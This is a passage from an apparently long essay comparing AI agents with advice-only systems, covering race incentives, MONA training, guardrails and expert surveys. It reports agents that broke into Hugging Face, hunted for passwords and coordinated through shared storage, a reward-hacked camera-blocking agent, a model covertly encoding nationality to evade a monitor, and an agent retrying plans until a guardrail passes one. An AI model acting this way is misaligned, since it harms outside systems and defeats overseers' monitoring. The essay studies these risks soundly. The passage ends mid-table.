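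This assumes that the improvement doesn't also help agents. If a firm can put the better adviser inside a scaffold and sell the result as an agent, the agent's payoffs also rise by 1, and the firm has the same reason to build agents as before. Bengio's argument therefore works best for improvements that apply only to advisers, such as a proof that the adviser has no hidden goals. A hospital or a government might pay extra for that proof, and it wouldn't cover an agent built from the same model.

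The proposal now has more funding. The governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero in October 2026, as Bengio (2026) announced in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. That is about six times what LawZero had raised by April, but far less than a full-scale Predictor would cost.

In the same piece, Bengio rejects the claims that America must reach self-improving AI before China and that each company must reach it before its rivals. He writes that neither country, nor any of the companies, is prepared to build AI safely. Their lack of preparation is a good reason for everyone to stop, but it doesn't remove the incentive to continue. Bengio gives a discouraging historical example from 1946, when the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race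 first.

Lawfare contributors challenge the idea of a race more directly. They argue that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy a leader's discoveries, and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers from switching. If copying cut the payoff for being the only firm to build agents from 5 to 2.5, a firm would do better to hold back whenever its rival did.

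It also matters that the game has no fixed end. Suppose the firms play it every year, and a firm that breaks an agreement faces a rival with agents from then on. It gains 2 in the year it defects (5 instead of 3) and loses 1 in each later year (2 instead of 3), so after three more years it is worse off. Holding back can therefore last, provided that each firm can detect cheating quickly. But a firm that expects its agents to give it a permanent lead also expects the game to end when it wins, so the threat of later losses doesn't deter it. This is one reason why agreement is harder to reach on superintelligence than on an ordinary new product.

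### Do customers and regulators already reward control?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that competition will make AI autonomous in every part of life. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. New methods have to become products, organisations then have to adopt them, and each stage can only move so fast. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to be controlling AI.

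In the game's terms, they think d is already large wherever mistakes are expensive. A company whose agent injures people loses customers, faces lawsuits and may lose its licence. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of their essay, cites self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has prospered while Uber and Tesla have struggled. Rules for each industry could then stop companies from competing by cutting corners on safety.

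Two decisions from late 2026 are examples of such rules. On 5 October, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the system issues it. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the prescriptions afterwards, and after that checks only a weekly sample. The system therefore changes from an adviser to an agent after the first 100 patients, when it no longer needs a doctor's approval before issuing each prescription.

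California, by contrast, barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, though it said nobody had been hurt. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo lost permission after a few visible failures despite its good average record, which suggests regulators can make d large even for a fairly safe agent.

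In both cases, however, the authorities controlled where an agent could operate and left the company free to build it. Waymo's cars continued to drive themselves on city streets, and Utah's pilot will give the AI more freedom if it goes well. If customers and regulators reward control, companies may build well-supervised agents, and systems that only advise may be an early stage. Both systems are also narrow, and their failures are easy to see and small enough for regulators to learn from.

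The same pressures are weaker where the risk of losing control is greatest. No customer or licensing office was watching the research agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them inside the company. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument. Liability also can't deter a company in proportion to the harm a catastrophe would do, since the company can lose no more than it owns, however many people die.

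Some critics expect competition to overcome the limits on adoption. In *AI is not normal technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical, but argues that the United States must not slow its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish predicts that profit and the rivalry with China will shorten the delays. Rapid growth in AI revenue supports this prediction for software, but Utah's 500 patients and California's freeways suggest that delays remain where agents can injure people.

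Narayanan and Kapoor also have doubts about international bans. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up to their essay, they call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. They would rather strengthen defences throughout society. Better defences would reduce the harm from an agent built despite a ban, and they don't require rivals to trust each other. But they would have to withstand a superintelligent agent if anyone built one.

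### Planning ability for later agents

Promoting advisers while restricting agents could make things worse if the restriction eventually failed. Without the restriction, early agents would plan poorly and make small mistakes that people would learn from. Under an advice-only rule, AI systems would become excellent at forecasting and planning before anyone let them act in the world. The first agent to appear after the rule collapsed could consult those systems, so it would be dangerous from the start.

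Some people worry about a planning overhang, in which agents could suddenly use the planning ability of existing advisers, much as new software could suddenly use a stock of computing power. Some of them conclude that developers should build agents sooner and slow down work on advisers that plan. They add that a planner of roughly human ability helps an agent more than it helps people, because people can already plan that well and the agent could not.

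The argument depends on how the rule ends. If it lasts until researchers know how to give agents safe goals, the delay has been useful. If it collapses after ten years without such progress, the world would suddenly face agents with ten years of improvements in planning. But people could have used the advisers during those years to fix software, monitor computer networks and study how to control agents. An honest adviser with a working guardrail might refuse to help a rogue agent, though a stolen copy without the guardrail would not refuse.

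Failures by weak agents are useful warnings only if people act on them. The Hugging Face attack was a limited failure of this kind, and it led OpenAI to change its safeguards and more people to call for a slowdown. But a gradual approach could give false confidence if stronger agents behaved differently. Developers have been selling agents since at least 2025, often built on the same models as their advisers, so the gap between what AI can plan and what it can do is much smaller today than it would be under a strict rule limiting agents.

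### Inevitable does not mean safe

Whether competition will produce agents is a separate question from how dangerous they would be. People who expect competition to produce agents sometimes overlook this and treat their prediction as an answer to the claim that agents are especially dangerous. If agents are dangerous, their being inevitable would make the outlook worse and make guardrails, shutdown mechanisms and penalties more urgent. Someone can also believe that agents are no more dangerous than advisers and still doubt that hospitals will use many of them soon.

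Believing that agents are inevitable can also make developers more likely to build them. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it safe. Such resignation can be enough to make two firms build agents even when both fear a catastrophe. Each builds them because it expects the other to, although it would have held back if it had trusted its rival to do the same.

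## Can an agent be restricted enough to be as safe as an adviser?

Even if competition makes agents inevitable, developers can still restrict them. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues listed four ways to do this. Developers can limit a system's intelligence by narrowing its knowledge to one field, and its goal-directedness by making it plan only a short way ahead. They can also limit its affordances, the actions available to it, either by giving it fewer possible actions or by having a second AI system check each action and block the harmful ones.

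The simplest of these restrictions is to shorten the list of actions an agent can take. In Utah's acne pilot, the short list of treatments limits the damage a mistake can do. This kind of limit is harder to enforce for a general agent, because a capable system may find uses for its permitted actions that nobody thought of. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used shared storage to exchange messages.

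### Many narrow services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed a large collection of "comprehensive AI services" instead of one general agent. Each service does a bounded task with limited resources and time. A superhuman translator, for example, would need to know a lot about the world but would use that knowledge only to translate. One of the services develops new ones, so the collection can learn to do whatever people ask, even if no single system in it can.

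On the power grid, one service would forecast demand, another would propose plans, and a third would look for flaws in them. A fourth would set the turbines to the values engineers chose. None of them would have a reason to resist being switched off, because long-term survival doesn't help finish a forecast due in ten seconds. Drexler argues that seeking power would make such a service worse at its job. His design mainly limits how goal-directed each service is, and a service can still be extremely intelligent within its task.

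Drexler also doubted that competition would force people to give up much more control than this. Companies and armies may have to let AI agents make tactical decisions within seconds. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and can play out over years, so people have time to take an AI's advice and still decide for themselves.

AI has since developed differently. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, argues that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had given the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. If one model does the forecasting, planning and checking for the grid, it may make the same mistake in all three. Drexler's follow-up, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, extends the report's idea to language models and still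 treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. But if a general model runs every service, the limits have to come from the instructions and scaffold around it, which are easy to change.

Critics also dispute Drexler's claim that general agents would offer no unique value. Someone who wants more money would pay a lot for an agent that could earn it by any means, with hardly any supervision.

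Many bounded services might also combine into something that behaves like an agent. Drexler wrote that the conditions for avoiding this needed further study, and that services could help people build dangerous agents. He expected a well-prepared world to keep such agents in check with its own superintelligent security services. About 700 agents joined in the Hugging Face attack, though each had one bounded task. They ran on general models and had broad access to computers, so the attack wasn't a fair test of Drexler's design. But it does show that setting small tasks isn't enough to keep a group of capable systems within bounds.

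### Shorter planning horizons

Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent may learn a long scheme that nobody understands. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to prevent this called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

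reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer decides whether to approve each step without seeing what happens next. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training favours only plans whose steps looked sensible to the overseer.

In one test, an agent in a simple simulated world earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box, then get both boxes into the hole and earn almost 2 points instead of almost 1, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, blocking the camera gets no credit for the second box, because it earns nothing immediately and the overseer sees no use in it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the original experiment's data and reports a cheating rate of 91.5% after ordinary training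 and 0% with MONA.

MONA also worked on language models in two-step tasks. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. After ordinary training, the model covertly encoded nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality caught almost nothing. The model trained with MONA didn't encode nationality in the rewritten text, and it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

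But MONA removes only the incentive for multi-step schemes. A model can still, in a single answer, flatter a user or trick the overseer into approving a bad step. Developers would have to keep each step too small to do unacceptable harm, and Farquhar and colleagues say it is uncertain how small that is for a strongly superhuman system. The protection also fails if approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on the loan decision that a frozen model then made, the hidden signals came back.

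In practice, developers might have to train a model to act as the overseer. Heath tried this in a small pilot. With the best version, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under a perfect overseer. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiment used about a million. The agent had probably learned too little to do the task, so the lack of cheating isn't very reassuring.

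MONA also limits an agent's ability by design. In a game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A human overseer would probably have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because the possible harm is still limited. Competition could push developers to lengthen the horizon. In the camera game, doing so tended to improve performance but made cheating more common.

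An agent trained this way resembles an adviser in that its long-range plans depend on human understanding. But the overseer does the slow work during training, so nobody has to approve every action afterwards.

### A Predictor that scores each action

LawZero's Predictor could also serve as a guardrail for an agent, blocking any proposed action whose estimated chance of harm exceeds a threshold.

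Suppose the check allows any action with up to a 10% risk of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, calculate that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would cause harm about 93% of the time (1 − 0.9^25). Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a threshold of about 0.04% for 25 actions, and about one in a hundred million for a million actions. An agent that takes more actions therefore needs a stricter check, which also blocks more useful work.

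The 2024 paper proposes judging an action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Suppose the Predictor has three theories of how a transformer works, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. Under these theories, the chance that an action will destroy the transformer is 1%, 5% and 60% respectively. The weighted average is about 5%, so a guardrail that used the average and a 10% limit would allow the action. A guardrail that counted the third theory as plausible would use its 60% estimate and block the action.

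The researchers tried this in a simulated game where an agent chose among ten options and too high a reward caused an explosion. Guardrails that included many unlikely theories prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. Those that included only the most likely theories allowed frequent explosions.

Even an honest Predictor can miss a harm that its data don't reveal. Suppose it learns about blackouts from a log filled in automatically by electricity meters. Every record fits both the theory that an action is harmful if it cuts off people's power and the theory that it is harmful if the log records a cut. The theories give different answers only for actions that cut off power and also disable the meters, and the data contain no such actions. A Predictor that favoured the second theory would honestly rate such an action as safe. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories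 under consideration and counting interference with the records as a harm in itself. This helps only with harms that someone has thought to record. It would not help with a new chemical that causes disease after thirty years, because the disease would not appear in any log in time.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that an agent also needs a cautious default action, because blocking an action while the agent is halfway through rerouting power could itself be dangerous.

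Guardrails of this kind have had mixed results with today's models. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, used language models to predict the consequences of agents' actions and blocked the risky actions. In digital office tasks, the guardrails raised the safety scores of all four agents by about 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used 6.3 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). In simulated household tasks, the share completed safely rose from 20% to 33% for one agent and fell for the other three. The predictors also tended to miss more risks when they had to look several steps ahead.

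When the researchers reversed the predictions for one agent, its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent can therefore score high on safety while finishing almost nothing. These results show that adding a forecast doesn't automatically make an agent safer, but the predictors were ordinary language models, so the experiment didn't test how well LawZero's design would work.

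The check also has to withstand a more capable agent. In this experiment, an agent whose action was blocked could revise it and try again. If a check wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting one through. The agent might do this without any harmful goal, by revising its plan until a version passed.

### Rules about what developers may build

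Some researchers want rules that limit agents before anyone deploys them. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues grade systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, the model has no influence on what the surrounding program does next. Higher up, it chooses tools and decides whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people increase with autonomy and that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

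*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent could still consult people often. It proposes that an independent body issue certificates describing how each agent behaves. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, warns that people may rely too much on a system even at the lowest level of autonomy.

In 2024, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues proposed banning dangerously capable AI systems designed to prefer whichever plan best serves a goal over a long period. Regulators would identify these systems by the resources needed to build them, rather than relying on safety tests.

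Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposes a third kind of limit in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, which is that developers avoid combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A highly intelligent general adviser would be acceptable because it has little autonomy, and a self-driving car would be acceptable because it is narrow.

The three rules give different answers for some imaginary systems, all of them general and superhuman:

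| System | Mitchell and colleagues | Cohen, Kolt and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser trained on fixed records | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Adviser rewarded for the ten-year results of its plans | Allow | Forbid | Allow |
| Agent that writes and runs code, trained only on hour-long tasks | Forbid | Probably allow | Forbid |

The adviser in the middle row has a reason to steer people, but a rule about autonomy wouldn't cover it. A rule about long-term planning might not cover the agent in the last row, which could still be dangerous. The model that Qi, Wright and colleagues trained to cheat attacked outside companies, although it showed no sign of seeking reward beyond its current task. Rules about autonomy are also easier to evade after release than rules about long-term planning, because a user can add a scaffold in an afternoon but can't easily undo years of training.

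### Is "agent or adviser" a false choice?

For narrow systems, the choice between an agent and an adviser often matters little. A system that can prescribe only from a short list of creams is safe enough to act on its own, and the list adds more protection than a doctor's approval would. Although agents are usually more dangerous than advisers, an agent trained with MONA and limited to small steps might be safer than an adviser rewarded for what its users do over the next ten years.

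These restrictions would make a superintelligent agent safer, but not by themselves as safe as an adviser without goals. MONA needs an overseer who understands each step, a guardrail needs a Predictor whose data reveal the danger, and an adviser needs a reader who can spot a bad plan. All of these safeguards weaken as plans become harder to understand. However, an adviser without goals doesn't search for plans that its reader will wrongly accept. A restricted agent would have the same advantage only if its training had also left it without goals that it could advance by getting past the check.

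Restrictions on agents are also easy to loosen gradually. A law can limit an AI to advising by requiring people to carry out every action, and an inspector can check whether they do. Explaining why an agent can safely plan ten steps ahead but not twelve is much harder, especially when a rival's agent already plans twelve.

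## How do the two sides frame the question?

Experts who have read the same proofs and incident reports still disagree about agents and advisers, partly because they start from different pictures of advanced AI. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for these pictures in a survey of 111 people who work on AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

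Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Safety researchers made up 9.3%, or about ten people at most, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings for four of them were:

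| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree with the first three statements, while those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to agree with the fourth and to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. The safety researchers differed from the others by about 1.5 points on whether people can always turn an AI off, but by less than 0.4 on whether it will develop a drive to preserve itself. The safety researchers and the others seem to disagree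 more about whether people could cope with advanced AI than about what it will be like.

The clusters are loose. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. At least a fifth of respondents must also have agreed with statements from both sides, since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

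Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of participants knew the term "instrumental convergence", the thesis about instrumental goals, at least fairly well. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people), 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn these terms. Participants also read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology, which barely changed their answers. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that information alone would resolve the disagreement.

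People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and only 87 participants reached the last third of the survey. The answers also predate the agent incidents of 2026. A newer study, *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people, often as a rival, and few discussed the infrastructure, companies or politics that AI depends on. The researchers searched for papers in September 2024, so the review can't show whether recent agents have changed anyone's mind.

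### A new species or a new electricity?

Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers compare building superintelligent agents that no one can yet control to creating "a new species with a superhuman intellect". They cite this worry as a reason to keep their own design free of goals. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and compare it to electricity and the internet. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of".

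Each comparison makes different questions seem important. Someone who compares AI to a species will ask what it wants, whether it will compete with people for resources, and whether anyone could get rid of it once it had spread. On this view, the choice between agents and advisers matters a great deal, because an adviser without goals isn't much like a species. Someone who compares AI to electricity will ask who owns it, how fast businesses will adopt it, and which safety rules they need. On that view, limiting a system to advice is one safety measure among many, useful in some industries and pointless in others.

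The attack on Hugging Face fits neither comparison well. Unlike electricity, the agents looked for passwords. But several of them also ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, whereas evolution has given animals a strong drive to survive. The agents' habits came from training, which a company can change or stop.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them, so wanting the systems to be docile isn't enough to make them so. It compares a model that broke out of its test environment to a screwdriver that plans its way out of the toolbox. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a tool can only do what its user intends, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who present "normal technology" as a description of AI, a prediction about it and a recommendation for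 how to treat it. An escaped agent is evidence against their claim that people can stay in control of AI, but not against their claim that people should.

Some of the dispute is about words. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the word "normal" even to electricity, which transformed the world, so the term is less dismissive than it sounds. They also consider superintelligence, as it is usually conceived, incoherent, and they don't try to predict what might follow the advanced AI they describe. They therefore largely decline to ask Bengio's main question.

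Others reject the vocabulary. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Emily Bender argues that the term "AI" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the current debate to 1990s science fiction and call that fiction's continued influence a scandal. This history may explain why people picture superintelligence as they do, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

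The two sides disagree about the facts, specifically whether training gives systems lasting goals and how quickly institutions can adapt to what those systems do. Values seem to matter less. In Field's survey, 57% of respondents agreed that some AIs may have welfare that people should care about, and this belief had little connection with most of their other beliefs.

### Who has to prove what?

Bengio and colleagues write that the precautionary principle "must be applied" to a danger that is extremely severe and whose likelihood nobody knows. Their examples are geoengineering and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They also point out that researchers have described ways of losing control of AI "without arguments proving their impossibility". Bareis and colleagues instead object to the lack of proof for the predictions themselves, finding "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims"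 about futures that nobody can prove or disprove.

An alternative is to weigh expected harm against expected benefit. Suppose agents would bring society 1 unit more benefit than advisers, and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. Society should then choose agents only if they add less than 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 10% with agents, the choice depends on the chance with advisers. If it is 8% with advisers, agents add 2 units of expected harm and society should choose advisers. If it is 9.5%, agents add only 0.5 units and society should choose agents.

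Published estimates of doom don't settle the choice between agents and advisers, because they cover AI as a whole. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses ranging from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky). Someone who accepts Hinton's estimate but thinks advisers are nearly as dangerous as agents has little reason to insist on advisers.

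Restrictions can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. If an agent could have designed a cancer drug a year sooner, some patients would die because agents were banned. Precaution could then be a reason to reject the ban as well as the agent, unless people have already decided which option is the safe default.

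How much risk agents add and how much harm a ban would do are factual questions, though nobody can answer them precisely. How to weigh a small chance of extinction against cures for people alive today is a question of values. The word "precaution" also makes the two sides sound further apart than they are. Bengio and colleagues say it means evaluating risks carefully before taking them, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. They could agree on much of the research and still disagree about what companies may build in the meantime.

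### Ideal advisers and real ones

Bengio and colleagues drew inspiration for Scientist AI from a "platonic and idealized version of a scientist". They contrast it with agents that companies train by today's methods. The comparison is a reasonable way to choose a research direction, but it is between a system that nobody has yet built at full scale and products whose faults are well known.

People on the other side sometimes do the reverse. Branwen's argument about the best possible agent, for example, assumes that the agent always knows when to act. People who favour giving AI more authority often imagine a system with a proven record, such as a driverless car that crashes less often, and compare it with fallible people.

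Whether an agent is more dangerous than an adviser depends heavily on how well people check the adviser's plans, as earlier figures from Anthropic's coding study illustrate. Suppose a model writes 100 plans and five are dangerous. An ideal reader would stop all five. A reader who caught only 13.6% of them, as the study's testers did with dangerous commands, would let about 4.3 through. An agent behind an automatic check that blocked 89%, as Anthropic's did, would carry out about 0.55 on average. The agent is therefore more dangerous than an adviser with an ideal reader, but much less dangerous than an adviser whose reader misses as much as the testers did.

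This comparison is still unfair, because a company could run the same check on an adviser's plans before anyone read them. If the reader then caught 13.6% of the remaining dangerous plans, about 0.48 would get through, making the adviser slightly safer than the agent. The calculation assumes that the rates for commands also apply to plans, and that the reader is no worse at spotting dangerous plans the check missed.

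Real readers may also become less skilled over time. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots give users an illusion of control and that relying on them too much erodes people's skills. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that in five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". Advisers could cause this as easily as agents if people stopped trying to understand what they approved. This would be one route to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

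The ideal adviser is the right comparison for asking whether agents can cause a kind of catastrophe that advisers can't, but anyone choosing between real systems has to allow for people who read advice in a hurry. How often readers catch bad plans is a factual question, but it is a question of values whether a person's understanding of a decision matters even when it doesn't improve the decision. Some of the confusion comes from the word "adviser", which covers systems with and without goals.

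### Is the future already settled?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has presented AI as an inevitable transformative force like electricity or the internet, according to Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor make the same comparison but reject technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society whatever people decide, and point to the slow spread of earlier technologies.

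Many people in the industry expect AI to take over the running of companies and governments. In a Harvard lecture in October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this expectation a "silent consensus" and said he despised it. He said people share it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, to rule over people permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point".

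Ball offers a factual argument against this resignation. Anyone who held the consensus view five or ten years ago and learned what AI can do today would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He accepts that he may be wrong if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat those run by people. (His published version, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), carries a note that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.)

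Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, describes how AI companies and the government pass off responsibility. The companies say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say they can't stop because of China. Each may be right about what it can achieve alone, but that doesn't mean they couldn't stop together.

### Who gains from talk of superintelligence?

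In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in *Noema*, James O'Sullivan gives a commercial explanation for the sense that superintelligence is inevitable. He argues that when AI companies warn of catastrophe, they present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment and little regulation. The warnings, he says, also draw attention away from present harms, such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers. He describes a process he calls "the manufacture of inevitability", in which predictions attract money and researchers that help make the predictions come true.

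One reply is that a claim can be both profitable and correct. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) takes up a question from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about people who make extreme claims for AI: "what if they're right?" It reports that at least ten people had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. They are unlikely to have left well-paid jobs to raise their employer's share price. Field's results don't fit the charge well either. Participants from industry were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, though they were a small group and most were not executives.

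The charge is strongest against companies that say superintelligence is dangerous and that only they can be trusted to build it. It is much weaker against the claim that nobody should build superintelligent agents, because the same companies would then have to give up their most promising products. O'Sullivan himself grants that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control and long-term risk.

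He also points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. That record was a good reason for doubt, but it has been a much weaker one since AI began producing major breakthroughs in mathematics in 2026. O'Sullivan is right to ask whether present harms should come before future ones, but that is a question of values, and the answer wouldn't change how likely an agent is to escape control.

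### The missing quadrant

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) charts views about AI on two axes. One is how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and clinical trials.

Technological determinists take only AI's power seriously, and expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep people safe. Defenders of the status quo want technology to fit existing institutions, and consider only the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously. On drug development, for example, determinists expect rapid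 cures, while their opponents reply that trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

The chart is useful, but the word "determinism" covers two beliefs. One is that superintelligence would overwhelm human institutions if anyone built it, and the other is that people can't avoid building it. The lab employee whom Teslo quotes holds both. Bengio comes close to the first but rejects the second, which is why he proposes a different design. An advice-only rule fits the missing quadrant quite well, since its supporters take AI's power seriously and would deliberately keep the person who has to act as a bottleneck. Kapoor and colleagues would still ask which bottlenecks are worth keeping.

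### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Later that month, AI leaders argued publicly over whether people should ever give superintelligent systems the power to decide. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems. She cited a February interview in which Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". He had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

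Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Williams argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that other Anthropic leaders have supported a handover much more explicitly. Anthropic says it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

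Amodei's distinction is different from the one between agents and advisers. A driverless car, for example, acts on its own but governs nobody, while an AI adviser could govern a country without taking any action if parliament passed everything it recommended unread. A company can therefore oppose a handover and still sell agents, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta do. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei made a similar point about his rivals, saying they repeat slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with the criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026).

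Much of this disagreement is about what "handover" means, but the two sides also differ in their values. Some people think that once AI prevents more deaths than human decision-makers do, keeping people in charge would be irrational or even unethical. Amodei says society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Better safety statistics could strengthen the case for handing over control, but they wouldn't answer Amodei's objection.

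The factual question is whether people could keep control of a superintelligence after building it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts it, and says the only alternative he knows of that is less bad than a handover is not to build superintelligence. A superintelligence that only advises would be another alternative if people could keep it that way. Mowshowitz thinks the other proposed approaches are either worse or too unstable to last. An advice-only rule is open to the objection that it is unstable, because anyone can break it with a little scaffold code.

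## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

Some people think the choice between agents and advisers matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, and others doubt it. Much of their dispute is about facts that researchers could measure. The table covers five questions and gives the predictions that follow from each side's arguments.

| Question | If the choice matters a great deal | If it matters little |
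|---|---|---|
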